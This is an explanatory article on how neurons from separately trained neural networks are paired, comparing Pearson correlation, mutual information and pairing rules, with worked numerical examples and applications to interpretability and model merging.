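# Similarity measures for pairing neurons across networks: Pearson correlation, mutual information and firing overlap

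## What does it mean to pair neurons from two networks?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and each contains many neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. In a convolutional image network, which applies the same weights at every position of the image, "neuron" means one channel.

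Some neurons have a function that a person can describe. For example, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found one that activates almost exactly when the previous token (a word or a piece of one) contains a comma. To find out whether a separately trained network has the same kind of neuron, researchers run both networks on the same inputs, score how similarly their neurons behave, and pair those with high scores. There are three kinds of score: Pearson correlation measures whether two activations rise and fall together in proportion, mutual information measures how much one activation reduces uncertainty about the other, and firing overlap measures whether two neurons are active on the same inputs.

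### Why neuron 17 need not match neuron 17

A neuron's position in its layer carries no information, so it can't be used to pair neurons from two networks. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden neurons. The first computes ReLU(x − 1) and the second ReLU(3 − x), where ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. The output is 2 times the first plus 5 times the second. At x = 2 both neurons give 1, so the output is 7. If the neurons swap positions and each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, the output is still 7, and it stays the same for every other x, because the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference.

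The same holds for a hidden layer of any width. Such a layer contributes

$$\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

to what comes next, where neuron j has incoming weights $w_j$, bias $b_j$ and outgoing weights $a_j$, and σ is the nonlinear function. Reordering the neurons reorders the sum. This is permutation symmetry, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of n neurons has n! orders, and the counts for separate layers multiply, so *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the product of these factorials as a lower bound on the relabellings of a plain multilayer network. For a single layer of 96 neurons the number is already about 10 to the power 150.

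Symmetry alone shows only that other orders of the neurons exist. Training is equally likely to produce any of them, because it draws the starting weights from the same distribution for every position in a layer and updates every position by the same rule. If someone shuffled the neurons at the start and trained on the same data, the finished network would be the same but shuffled. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) started from this point in *Convergent Learning*, an early study of the question, and asked how closely reordering one network's neurons could align it with another network. Reordering might not have helped at all, because two networks with different random seeds differ in more than order, and a neuron in one may have no counterpart in the other.

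### From activations to a table of scores

The first step is to choose a probe dataset, the inputs on which both networks will run. Li and colleagues used the whole validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens of text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) repeated their procedure on checkpoints from across training, using 5 million tokens. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) used about 10 million tokens for language models and 50,000 generated images for vision models.

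Next, we record each neuron's activation on every input. This list of values is the neuron's activation vector. Matching uses only this vector, so two neurons with identical vectors count as identical even if their weights differ. In a convolutional layer, each position in each image adds an entry to the vector.

The entries have to line up between the networks, but two language models may split the same text into different tokens. Suppose one splits "unlikely" into "un" and "likely" and the other into "unlike" and "ly". The only boundaries they share are the start and end of the word. Dravid and colleagues keep only the shared boundaries and average each neuron's activations between them, so here each neuron would get one value for the whole word. For image models with different grids of positions, they resample one grid to match the other.

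One then scores every neuron of network A against every neuron of network B and puts the scores in a similarity matrix, with a row for each neuron of A and a column for each neuron of B. Li and colleagues compared neurons only within the same layer, so their first layer, with 96 channels, needed 9,216 scores. Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons across all layers, and with 98,304 neurons in each model, that makes about 9.7 billion scores per pair of models.

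### Three ways to read pairs off the table

The table does not yet say who belongs with whom. Here is a constructed one for two layers of three neurons, with higher scores meaning more alike:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **A3** | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

*Best-partner pairing* (Li and colleagues call it semi-matching) gives each neuron of A its highest-scoring partner in B. A1 and A2 both get B1, and A3 gets B2. The scores add up to 2.15, and B3 has no partner.

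*One-to-one assignment* uses every neuron once and maximises the total score. The best of the six possible assignments is A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3, with a total of 2.00. It does not pair A1 with B1, even though they have the highest score in the table, because A2 could then score at most 0.30.

*Mutual nearest neighbours* keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's highest scorer. A1 and B1 qualify. A2's best partner is B1 and A3's is B2, but B1 and B2 both score highest with A1. The rule therefore returns one pair and leaves four neurons unpaired.

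Each rule can mislead in its own way. The result of best-partner pairing depends on which network one starts from. If we start from B in the table above, B1 and B2 both get A1, B3 gets A3, and the total is 2.05. Best-partner pairing also inflates the scores of wide networks, because a good partner is easier to find when there are more neurons to choose from. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives a toy case in which two networks of three neurons each have a similarity of 0 to one another, yet both score a perfect 1 against a third network with six neurons.

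One-to-one assignment avoids this but can force neurons into poor matches. Li and colleagues found that it agreed with best-partner pairing for most neurons, especially the high-scoring ones, but that where the two rules differed, its pairs were often much worse. They suggested that one network might have six neurons for human faces where the other has five, leaving the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Standard algorithms find the best assignment quickly, without trying all n! orders. Strict one-to-one assignment also requires layers of equal size. For unequal layers, Khosla and Williams proposed a "soft" version that lets a neuron divide its match among several partners.

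Mutual nearest neighbours has the strictest pairing condition of the three rules, but it sets no minimum score. If A3 scored 0.30 with B2 instead of 0.40, the rule would pair A3 with B3 even though their score is only 0.35.

The choice of pairing rule can change the reported similarity considerably. *SharedSAE* (2026) compares two sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model from different seeds. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. The activation correlation between the two sets of features was 0.770 under best-partner pairing and 0.871 under mutual nearest neighbours. The mutual rule gives a higher figure because it drops the features that match badly, and it would do the same with neurons.

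The right pairing rule depends on what the pairs are for. Best-partner pairing suits the question of whether networks learn the same units, because it finds each neuron's closest counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues used it on five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. After subtracting a chance baseline, they counted only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons in one medium-sized model as universal. Dravid and colleagues have since used mutual nearest neighbours to study the same question in models of up to 30 billion parameters. The number of pairs grew roughly as the neuron count to the power 0.5 to 0.7, so ten times the neurons brought only three to five times the pairs.

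Pairs also serve as a shortlist of neurons worth interpreting, because a unit that appears in two separate networks probably tracks something in the data. A strict matching rule is better for this purpose, since missing a pair does little harm. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, 2023) used mutual nearest neighbours because the rule discards noisy matches. In a single hand-picked example from the 2026 work, a paired neuron identified JavaScript functions in a mixed set of code with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is perfect), while an unpaired neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

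Merging two networks into one needs a full one-to-one assignment, because every neuron must be combined with one from the other network. If the two-neuron network from earlier is averaged with its swapped twin position by position, without matching neurons first, the incoming weights 1 and −1 cancel. The merged network then outputs 7 for every input, although both parents output 15 at x = 0. Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, aligned the neurons of small image classifiers before averaging. The merged networks kept what their parents had learned, whereas naive averaging damaged it. *Interfaces and Modules* describes current model merging as exploiting permutation symmetry.

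### How neurons fire

Any comparison of neurons depends heavily on how the values in their activation vectors are distributed. They rarely follow a bell curve, partly because of the nonlinear function. ReLU turns every negative sum into exactly 0. GELU (Gaussian error linear unit), used in GPT-2, multiplies the sum z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so negative sums give outputs that are close to zero but not exactly zero. For z = −0.5 it gives −0.15, and for z = −3 about −0.004. For z = 2 it gives 1.95, close to ReLU's 2.

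A neuron *fires* on an input when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, and its *firing rate* is the fraction of the probe dataset on which it fires. With ReLU the natural threshold is zero, as Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, point out. A ReLU neuron with activations 0, 0, 3.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 on ten inputs has a firing rate of 0.2. Gurnee and colleagues use zero for GELU as well. (They call the resulting fraction "activation sparsity", a term that other papers use for the fraction of zeros.)

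A neuron is *sparse* when its firing rate is low. *BitSparse* (2026) measured Nemotron-H-8B, a language model that uses the square of ReLU, and found that 92.73% of hidden activations were zero, so the average neuron fires on about 7 tokens in 100. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) raised the share of zeros above 99% by adding a mild penalty on activation size during training, with little loss in performance. But many recent language models use smoother functions than ReLU, and their neurons can be called sparse only relative to a chosen threshold.

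A *heavy-tailed* neuron gets most of its variance from a few extreme values. Suppose a neuron gives +1 on 49 inputs, −1 on another 49, and +20 and −20 on the last two. The mean is 0 and the squares add up to 898. The two extreme inputs contribute 800 of that, or 89%. This neuron is not sparse, since it fires on half of its inputs. The usual measure of heavy tails is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised values minus 3, which is 0 for a bell curve and about 37 here. In Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found activations sharply peaked at zero with heavy tails on both sides. The neurons that pair well seem to be the heavy-tailed ones. In the models of Gurnee and colleagues, universal neurons had very high kurtosis before the nonlinearity, while the rest looked close to a bell curve.

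A *dead* neuron never fires on the probe dataset; with ReLU, its activation vector is all zeros. Voita and colleagues ran OPT, a family of ReLU language models, on over 20 million tokens and found that more than 70% of neurons were dead in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter version. They noted that the data may not have contained the inputs that trigger these neurons. For example, a neuron that fires at random on one token in 50 million has about a two-in-three chance of never firing in 20 million tokens.

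### What one may ask of a score

Suppose a neuron in network A has the activation vector (0, 1, 0, 4) on four inputs. Which activation vectors on those same inputs should make a neuron in network B count as the same neuron?

If a neuron in network A has activations (0, 1, 0, 4), a neuron in network B with activations (0, 10, 0, 40) should surely count as a match. With ReLU, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's function, a symmetry that *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes alongside permutation. The size of an activation is therefore partly arbitrary, and Li and colleagues chose correlation because it ignores scale. A constant shift is arbitrary in much the same way. If B's vector is (3, 4, 3, 7), the next layer can cancel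 the extra 3 through its own bias.

It is harder to decide whether a neuron whose sign is flipped, giving activations such as (0, −1, 0, −4), should count as a match. A ReLU neuron cannot produce negative activations. With tanh, an older nonlinearity that is symmetric around zero, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, so the flipped neuron is equivalent to the original. Most recent language models use a gated design, in which a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second weighted sum. Flipping the signs of that second sum and the outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. The sign of a neuron in such a model is therefore arbitrary, and a score that counts only positive agreement will miss real counterparts.

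The neuron (0, 4, 0, 1) fires on the same inputs but with the strengths reversed. Whether it counts as the same neuron depends on whether we care only about *when* a neuron fires or also about *how strongly*, and the three families of score give different results here.

Finally, a similarity measure should ideally have a known value for *unrelated* neurons. Two neurons that each fire on 90% of inputs, independently of each other, will fire together on 81% of them, so a high overlap can be mistaken for a real match. Even when a score averages zero for unrelated neurons, some unrelated pairs can score high by chance, and a pairing rule picks the highest values in a very large table. When Dravid and colleagues scrambled the inputs of one network so that no true correspondence could survive, the mutual rule still returned between 20 and 100 pairs.

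## What does Pearson correlation count as similar?

Pearson correlation gives two neurons a high score when their activations rise and fall together in proportion. Suppose a neuron in network A has activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ on the n inputs of the probe dataset, with mean $\bar{x}$, and a neuron in network B has activations $y_1, \dots, y_n$ on the same inputs, with mean $\bar{y}$. Their correlation is

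$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

An input adds to the numerator when both neurons are above their own means or both are below, and subtracts from it when one is above and the other is below. The denominator rescales the result so that r lies between −1 and 1. If either neuron gives the same value on every input, the denominator is zero and r is undefined.

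### What the formula ignores and what it keeps

Subtracting the means removes any constant offset, and dividing by the spread removes scale. The neuron (0, 1, 0, 4) from the last section therefore has a correlation of exactly 1 with both (0, 10, 0, 40) and (3, 4, 3, 7).

Pearson correlation ignores scale, which matters in practice because similar channels can have very different average activations in different networks. Li and colleagues found that a channel in the second convolutional layer that responds to horizontal lines averaged 121.8 in one network, while similar channels in two others averaged about 27. Within a layer, the most active channels had average activations one or two orders of magnitude above the least active.

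Reversing the sign of a neuron's activations reverses the sign of its correlations. The neuron (0, −1, 0, −4) has a correlation of −1 with (0, 1, 0, 4), so pairing rules, which select the highest score, would rank it last as a partner. In gated language models, a neuron's sign is arbitrary, so finding such counterparts would require ranking partners by the absolute value of r.

It also keeps the relative strength of responses. The neuron (0, 4, 0, 1) fires on the same inputs as (0, 1, 0, 4), but with the strengths reversed. Both have a mean of 1.25, so the calculation is short:

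| Input | x | y | x − 1.25 | y − 1.25 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 1.5625 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | −0.25 | 2.75 | −0.6875 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 1.5625 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.75 | −0.25 | −0.6875 |

The products add up to 1.75, and the squared deviations add up to 10.75 for each neuron, so r = 1.75 / 10.75, or about 0.16. The only positive products come from the two inputs on which both neurons are silent. The inputs on which both fire lower r, because each time one neuron is above its mean and the other is slightly below.

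The square of r is the share of one neuron's variance that the best straight line predicts from the other neuron's activations. If we had to guess x without knowing y, the best constant guess would be 1.25, and the squared errors would add up to 10.75. Predicting x from y with the best straight line lowers that sum to 10.47, a reduction of less than 3%, which matches r² = 0.16². A threshold of 0.5 therefore accepts pairs with three quarters of the variance unexplained, and a threshold of 0.7 accepts pairs with about half unexplained.

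### Computing billions of correlations in one pass

The formula seems to require two passes over the data, one for the means and one for the deviations. Multiplying out the brackets removes the need for the second:

$$r = \frac{P - n\bar{x}\bar{y}}{\sqrt{(Q_x - n\bar{x}^2)(Q_y - n\bar{y}^2)}}$$

Here P is the sum of the products $x_i y_i$, and $Q_x$ and $Q_y$ are the sums of each neuron's squared activations. One can update these sums and the two means with each input. In the example above, the products add up to 8 and n times the product of the means is 6.25, so their difference is again 1.75. The squares add up to 17 for each neuron, and 17 − 6.25 = 10.75.

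Gurnee and colleagues used this method for their GPT-2 models. They kept a running mean and a running sum of squares for each neuron in each model, and a table for the pair of models with the running sum of products for every pair of neurons. After each batch of text, one matrix multiplication gives all the new products, and graphics processors are built for that operation. They could then discard the activations.

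With 98,304 neurons per model, 100 million tokens and four bytes per number, storing the activations of two models would take about 79 terabytes, while the table of products takes only about 39 gigabytes. (Gurnee and colleagues give 36 petabytes for the activations, which doesn't fit their counts.) Filling the table requires roughly 10¹⁸ multiplications and as many additions, which a processor sustaining 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in five to six hours.

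Rounding can make the computed value of r inaccurate. If a neuron's mean is large compared with its spread, the formula subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers, which loses most of the accurate digits. Subtracting a rough estimate of each neuron's mean from its activations before applying the formula fixes this without changing r, because constant offsets don't affect r.

Correlation is the usual score largely because it takes little compute. Li and colleagues reported most of their results as correlations because correlation is simpler and faster to compute than mutual information. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* used Pearson correlation in 2025, and so did Dravid and colleagues in 2026, for models with up to about 2 million neurons. Comparing two models of that size gives 4 trillion pairs, or 16 terabytes of scores, so one would have to compute the table block by block and keep only each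 neuron's best partners.

Comparing fewer pairs of layers also saves work. Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's best partner is usually at a similar depth in the other network, and they suggested comparing only nearby layers in larger models. In a 24-layer model, comparing each layer with its counterpart and the layers on either side would reduce the number of layer pairs from 576 to 70.

### Two alternatives: the dot product and Spearman correlation

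The unnormalised dot product, $\sum_i x_i y_i$, leaves out both the centring and the rescaling in Pearson correlation. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) uses it to align networks before merging them, looking for the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total squared difference between paired activation vectors. The squared difference between x and y is $\sum_i x_i^2 + \sum_i y_i^2 - 2\sum_i x_i y_i$. The first two terms add up to the same total under every assignment, so the assignment with the smallest total difference is the one with the largest sum of dot products.

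This argument works only if every neuron is used exactly once. Suppose network A has the neurons A1 = (0, 1, 0, 4) and A2 = (6, 5, 6, 5), and network B has exact copies of them, B1 and B2. The dot product of A1 with B1 is 17, but with B2 it is 25, because B2's activations are large. Best-partner pairing would therefore match A1 to B2, although their correlation is −0.76. One-to-one assignment chooses the correct pairs because their dot products total 17 + 122 = 139, while those of the swapped pairs total 25 + 25 = 50.

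Ainsworth and colleagues reported that matching neurons by correlation worked as well for merging networks as matching by dot product. They preferred the dot product because it was easier to implement and, in their view, more principled. The two measures can still produce different matchings, because neurons with large activations dominate a sum of dot products, while a sum of correlations weights every neuron equally. Khosla and Williams point out that the dot product equals the Pearson correlation if each activation vector is first centred and scaled to length 1.

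Spearman rank correlation discards more information than Pearson correlation. It replaces each activation with its rank among that neuron's activations, gives tied values their average rank, and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. So it equals 1 whenever the two neurons order the inputs identically, even if the relation between their activations is strongly curved. For (0, 1, 0, 4) and (0, 4, 0, 1), the ranks are (1.5, 3, 1.5, 4) and (1.5, 4, 1.5, 3), and the Spearman correlation is 0.78, compared with a Pearson correlation of 0.16. Ranking reduces the gap between the responses 1 and 4 to a single step, so swapping them lowers the correlation only a little.

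Whether Spearman correlation improves on Pearson depends on the neurons. It compares ranks, which limit the influence of extreme values but also magnify differences that hardly matter. A GELU neuron gives many slightly different values close to zero, and a step in rank among those counts as much as a step between a weak response and a strong one. Spearman correlation is also harder to compute at scale. Each rank depends on all the other activations of the same neuron, so one has to sort the activations before comparing any neurons, and a single pass with running sums is not enough.

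### The founding study: four image networks in 2015

Li and colleagues trained four networks modeled on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Each had five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and performed almost identically, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84% on the ImageNet validation set.

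A conv1 channel's activation vector has about 151 million entries, one for each position in a 55 by 55 grid for each of the 50,000 validation images. In conv3 to conv5, where the grid is 13 by 13, the vector has about 8 million entries.

For each channel of the first network, Net1, they then looked for the most correlated channel in the same layer of the second, Net2. Some conv1 channels had almost perfect counterparts, with correlations close to 1, while the worst best partners scored only about 0.3. Deeper in the network, good partners were much rarer:

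| Layer | Channels | Net1 channels with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

In conv4, only about 30 of 384 channels had a partner above 0.5, and 0.5 is not a demanding threshold.

The two networks may share features in conv4 even where no pair of neurons is highly correlated, because correlation compares single neurons and falls quickly when one network divides a feature among several. Suppose a neuron in network A outputs 1 on two of eight inputs and 0 on the rest, while network B has one neuron that outputs 1 only on the first of those two inputs and another that outputs 1 only on the second. A's neuron has a correlation of 0.65 with each of them, although their sum reproduces it exactly. For a rare feature split evenly among k neurons, each correlation is roughly 1/√k, so a neuron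 whose feature is split among four would have no partner above 0.5, even though the second network contains the whole feature.

Li and colleagues tested for this by predicting each channel of one network from a weighted sum of channels in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In conv2, a sum of 2.5 channels on average predicted nearly as well as a sum over all 256 without the penalty. In conv1, they settled on a model with 4.7 channels on average, which was somewhat less accurate. So at least in the early layers, part of what looks unmatched in one network is spread over a few neurons in the other. In conv3 to conv5, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain why. The deeper layers may have learned different features, or the prediction method may have failed.

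Splitting also explains why some channels scored much lower under one-to-one assignment than with their best partner. Besides the hypothetical example of human faces in the last section, Li and colleagues found a real case in which four channels in Net1 and three in Net2 responded to green objects. One-to-one assignment therefore has to pair at least one of the four with a channel that responds to something else.

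*Harmony in Diversity* (2024) examined one-to-one assignments between two image classifiers (ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled pictures) and found that 25% to 50% of neurons were not paired with the neuron they correlated with most. A low correlation within an assigned pair is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has no counterpart. Its highest correlation with any neuron in the other network is better evidence of whether it has one.

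### Rosetta Neurons: the same place in the same image

Li and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their random seed. *Rosetta Neurons* applied correlation to eight vision models with different architectures and training tasks. Five analyse images, and three are GANs (generative adversarial networks), which produce images from random noise.

A GAN does not take an image as input, so the method pairs each GAN with one of the other models. The GAN generates a set of images, 1,600 in the main experiments, and the other model processes the same images. Each channel has an activation map for every image, a grid of values that shows where the channel responds. If two maps differ in size, the method enlarges the smaller one by interpolation. The score for two channels is the Pearson correlation between their activation values across all images and positions.

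Including the positions makes the score stricter. Suppose one neuron responds to a dog's nose and another to its tail. If we average each map into a single number per image, both neurons are active only on dog pictures and may correlate perfectly. If we keep the positions, the correlation is low or negative because the neurons respond in different places. For example, with one dog picture and one other picture, each with two positions, the vectors might be (5, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 0). The correlation of the averages is then 1, and the correlation over positions is −0.33.

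The method then keeps only mutual neighbours, meaning pairs in which each neuron is among the other's five highest scorers. This is looser than the strict rule from the first section. In their 2026 study, Dravid and colleagues tightened it to the single highest scorer. To find units common to many models, *Rosetta Neurons* matched each of the other models to the GAN and kept the GAN channels that had a partner in all of them. Grouping near-duplicates typically left about 50 shared concepts, including object parts, contours and colours.

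A high correlation shows that two neurons respond alike on the probe dataset, but it doesn't show what they respond to. For example, one matched pair seemed to represent a dog's tongue, but in a picture where the tongue was not visible, both neurons were active where it would normally be. They may have been responding to the surrounding mouth. Activations on ordinary images can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the tongue and its surroundings nearly always appear together.

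In 2023 the method failed on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps. The proposed explanation was that the noisy image passed into each step mattered more than any single unit. The 2026 study did find matches in versions of diffusion models that generate the image in one step.

### Aligning networks before combining them

Merging relies on one-to-one assignment. *REPAIR* (2022) writes out the objective that Li and colleagues introduced, which is to order B's neurons so that the sum of the correlations between paired neurons is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best order exactly. One then reorders B's neurons, moves their incoming and outgoing weights with them, and averages the two networks weight by weight. In networks with residual connections, several layers add their outputs to a shared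 running total, so all of those layers need the same order for the rearranged network to compute the same function as before.

Uriot and Izzo tested alignment on 200 pairs of small networks for each of two image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the parent networks were about 40% accurate. Averaging them without alignment gave 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while averaging after alignment gave about 25%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, moving from one parent's weights to the other's after aligning by correlation caused almost no rise in error. The MNIST networks also matched well neuron by neuron, with an average of 203 pairs out of 512 neurons having a correlation of at least 0.7.

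On CIFAR-10, aligning networks with canonical correlation analysis gave better merged networks than aligning them with Pearson correlation. Canonical correlation analysis finds weighted combinations of neurons in the two networks that correlate as strongly as possible. Uriot and Izzo suggested this was better because neurons trained on harder data have many-to-many relationships, which fits with what Li and colleagues saw in the early layers of their networks.

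Correlation-based alignment is still in use. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) applies it to similar layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, so that several layers can share one set of weights, which makes the model smaller. Tatro and colleagues correlated the weighted sums before the nonlinearity instead of the activations after it, according to the survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024). Another method matches neurons by their weights alone. Ainsworth and colleagues found that it performed about as well in their experiments and was orders of magnitude faster, since it needs no data.

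Even with the best assignment, a merged neuron can respond more weakly than either parent. In the first hidden layer, its weighted sum is the average of its parents' weighted sums. If those each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the average has a variance of only 0.75. Differences in scale also cause trouble, because two neurons can have a correlation of 1 while one is ten times as active as the other. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that mismatched activation statistics can keep a merged network's error high even after a good alignment. *REPAIR* addresses this by rescaling the activations after alignment.

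## What does mutual information detect that correlation does not?

Pearson correlation captures only linear relations between activations. Mutual information captures relations of any shape, because it measures how much knowing one activation reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero only if the two activations are statistically independent, as Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger point out in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004). Correlation can be zero even when two activations are closely related, if the relation is not linear.

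### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. If a neuron X takes the value a on a share p(a) of the inputs, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log p(a)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If we record only whether a neuron fires, a neuron that fires on half of its inputs has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. One that fires on 10% of inputs has an entropy of 0.33 nats, because it is more predictable: guessing "silent" is right 90% of the time. A neuron whose value never changes has an entropy of zero.

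Mutual information compares the entropies of two neurons with the entropy of the pair:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a,b) is the share of inputs on which X has the value a and Y has the value b. If the neurons are independent, p(a,b) equals p(a)p(b) for every combination, so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero. If Y's value determines X's value, the mutual information equals H(X). Mutual information cannot exceed the smaller of the two entropies.

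On a probe dataset of four inputs, two neurons with activations (0, 1, 0, 4) and (0, 4, 0, 1) have a correlation of only 0.16 but the highest mutual information possible for them. Each neuron is 0 on half of the inputs and takes each of its other two values on a quarter, so each has an entropy of 1.04 nats. The pair takes the values (0, 0), (1, 4) and (4, 1) in the same proportions, so its joint entropy is also 1.04 nats. The mutual information is therefore 1.04 + 1.04 − 1.04 = 1.04 nats.

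### Why relabelling makes no difference

The second neuron is the first with the values 1 and 4 swapped. Any such one-to-one relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged, because the formula uses only how often values occur, not what they are. For continuous activations, the formula uses probability densities. Stretching a neuron's scale changes its density, but it changes the joint density by the same factor, so the two cancel in the ratio. Kraskov and colleagues give this proof for smooth relabellings. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues state the rule more generally in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026), and add that a function that merges values cannot raise mutual information. ReLU is such a function, so two ReLU neurons share no more information after the nonlinearity than before it.

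Mutual information is unaffected by scale, constant offsets and sign. The invariance to sign is useful in gated language models, where a neuron's sign is arbitrary. But mutual information is also unaffected by how a neuron's responses rank from weak to strong, which is harder to defend. Suppose one neuron responds strongly to dogs and weakly to wolves, and another does the reverse. If the strengths are consistent, the two neurons get the highest possible score, although most people would describe them differently.

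### The link with correlation for Gaussian activations

For one kind of data, the two measures carry the same information about a pair. Suppose the activations x and y are jointly Gaussian, so that each follows a bell curve and x equals a linear function of y plus bell-curved noise. The entropy of a bell curve with variance σ² is ½ log(2πeσ²). Once we know y, x still follows a bell curve, but its variance shrinks to σ²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the Pearson correlation, because the best straight line explains a share ρ² of it. Mutual information is the entropy of x minus the entropy that remains once we know y:

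$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\sigma^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(2\pi e\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)\big) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14 nats of mutual information, 0.7 gives 0.34, 0.9 gives 0.83, and 0.99 gives 1.96. Mutual information grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Because it rises with the absolute value of ρ, both measures rank positively correlated pairs in the same order, and best-partner pairing gives the same partners. A correlation of −0.9 also gives 0.83 nats, so mutual information would rank that pair as high as one with a correlation of 0.9.

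One-to-one assignment can still differ between the two measures, because it depends on the sum of the scores. Suppose A1 has a correlation of 0.99 with B1 and 0.7 with B2, while A2 has 0.7 with B1 and 0.3 with B2. Total correlation is higher for A1–B2 and A2–B1, at 1.40 against 1.29, but total mutual information is higher for A1–B1 and A2–B2, at 2.01 nats against 0.67, because mutual information gives much more weight to the nearly perfect match.

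The Gaussian formula doesn't carry over to other distributions. Foster and Grassberger (2010), in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*, corrected a claim by Kraskov and colleagues that a given correlation always implies at least the Gaussian amount of mutual information. Relabelling a neuron's values can change its correlations but not its mutual information, so any useful lower bound also depends on how each variable is distributed. For example, two identical neurons that are either on or off, and on for half of the inputs, have a correlation of 1. The Gaussian formula gives infinite mutual information for that correlation, but the neurons share only 0.69 nats.

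### A squared neuron and a direction split by sign

Suppose neuron A takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and neuron B always outputs the square of A's value. The products of the two activations are −8, −1, 0, 1 and 8, which add to 0. A's mean is also 0, so the correlation is 0. But A's value determines B's, so the mutual information equals B's entropy, 1.05 nats. For example, A might measure the contrast across an edge, positive when the left side is brighter and negative when the right side is, while B responds to strong edges of either kind. Because A takes negative values, this example needs a network with tanh or gated neurons.

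Suppose two ReLU networks compute the same weighted sum z, which follows a bell curve centered on zero. Network A has a neuron ReLU(z) and network B has a neuron ReLU(−z). A's neuron fires when z is positive and B's fires when z is negative, so they never fire together. Their correlation is −0.47, and a rule that pairs neurons with high correlations would reject this pair.

If we know whether A's neuron fires, we know for certain whether B's does, and the mutual information between the two is log 2, or 0.69 nats. A Gaussian pair would need a correlation of 0.87 to have as much. But when A's neuron is silent, B's could have any positive value, so the two are perfectly informative about each other only if we record activations as fired or not fired.

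Both networks have learned the same direction in their inputs, so a researcher looking for shared directions has reason to count these as the same neuron. For most other purposes they are different. They respond to opposite inputs, so they would get opposite descriptions. Removing A's neuron changes its network's output only on inputs where B's neuron outputs 0. Averaging their incoming weights, as in a merge, gives zero. A ReLU network that has only B's neuron also can't rebuild A's from it, because B's neuron outputs 0 wherever A's is active.

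The same objection doesn't apply to gated neurons that always have opposite signs, because they are active on the same inputs. Mutual information gives a high score in both cases, so anyone who uses it for pairing should also check whether the two neurons are active together.

### Estimating it with a histogram

The formula needs the probabilities p(a,b), which we have to estimate from recorded activations. Li and colleagues added mutual information to their 2015 study because correlation might miss some forms of dependence, and they found that it gave similar matches. They estimated it with a histogram, in four steps:

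1. Draw 60,000 random samples, each giving the activations of both neurons at the same position in the same image.
2. Divide each neuron's range into bins that each hold 5% of its activations, and add a special bin for all values up to 0.000001, because many activations lie at or near zero.
3. Count how many samples fall into each combination of bins. With 21 bins per neuron, there are 441 combinations.
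4. Divide the counts by 60,000 and put the resulting shares into the formula.

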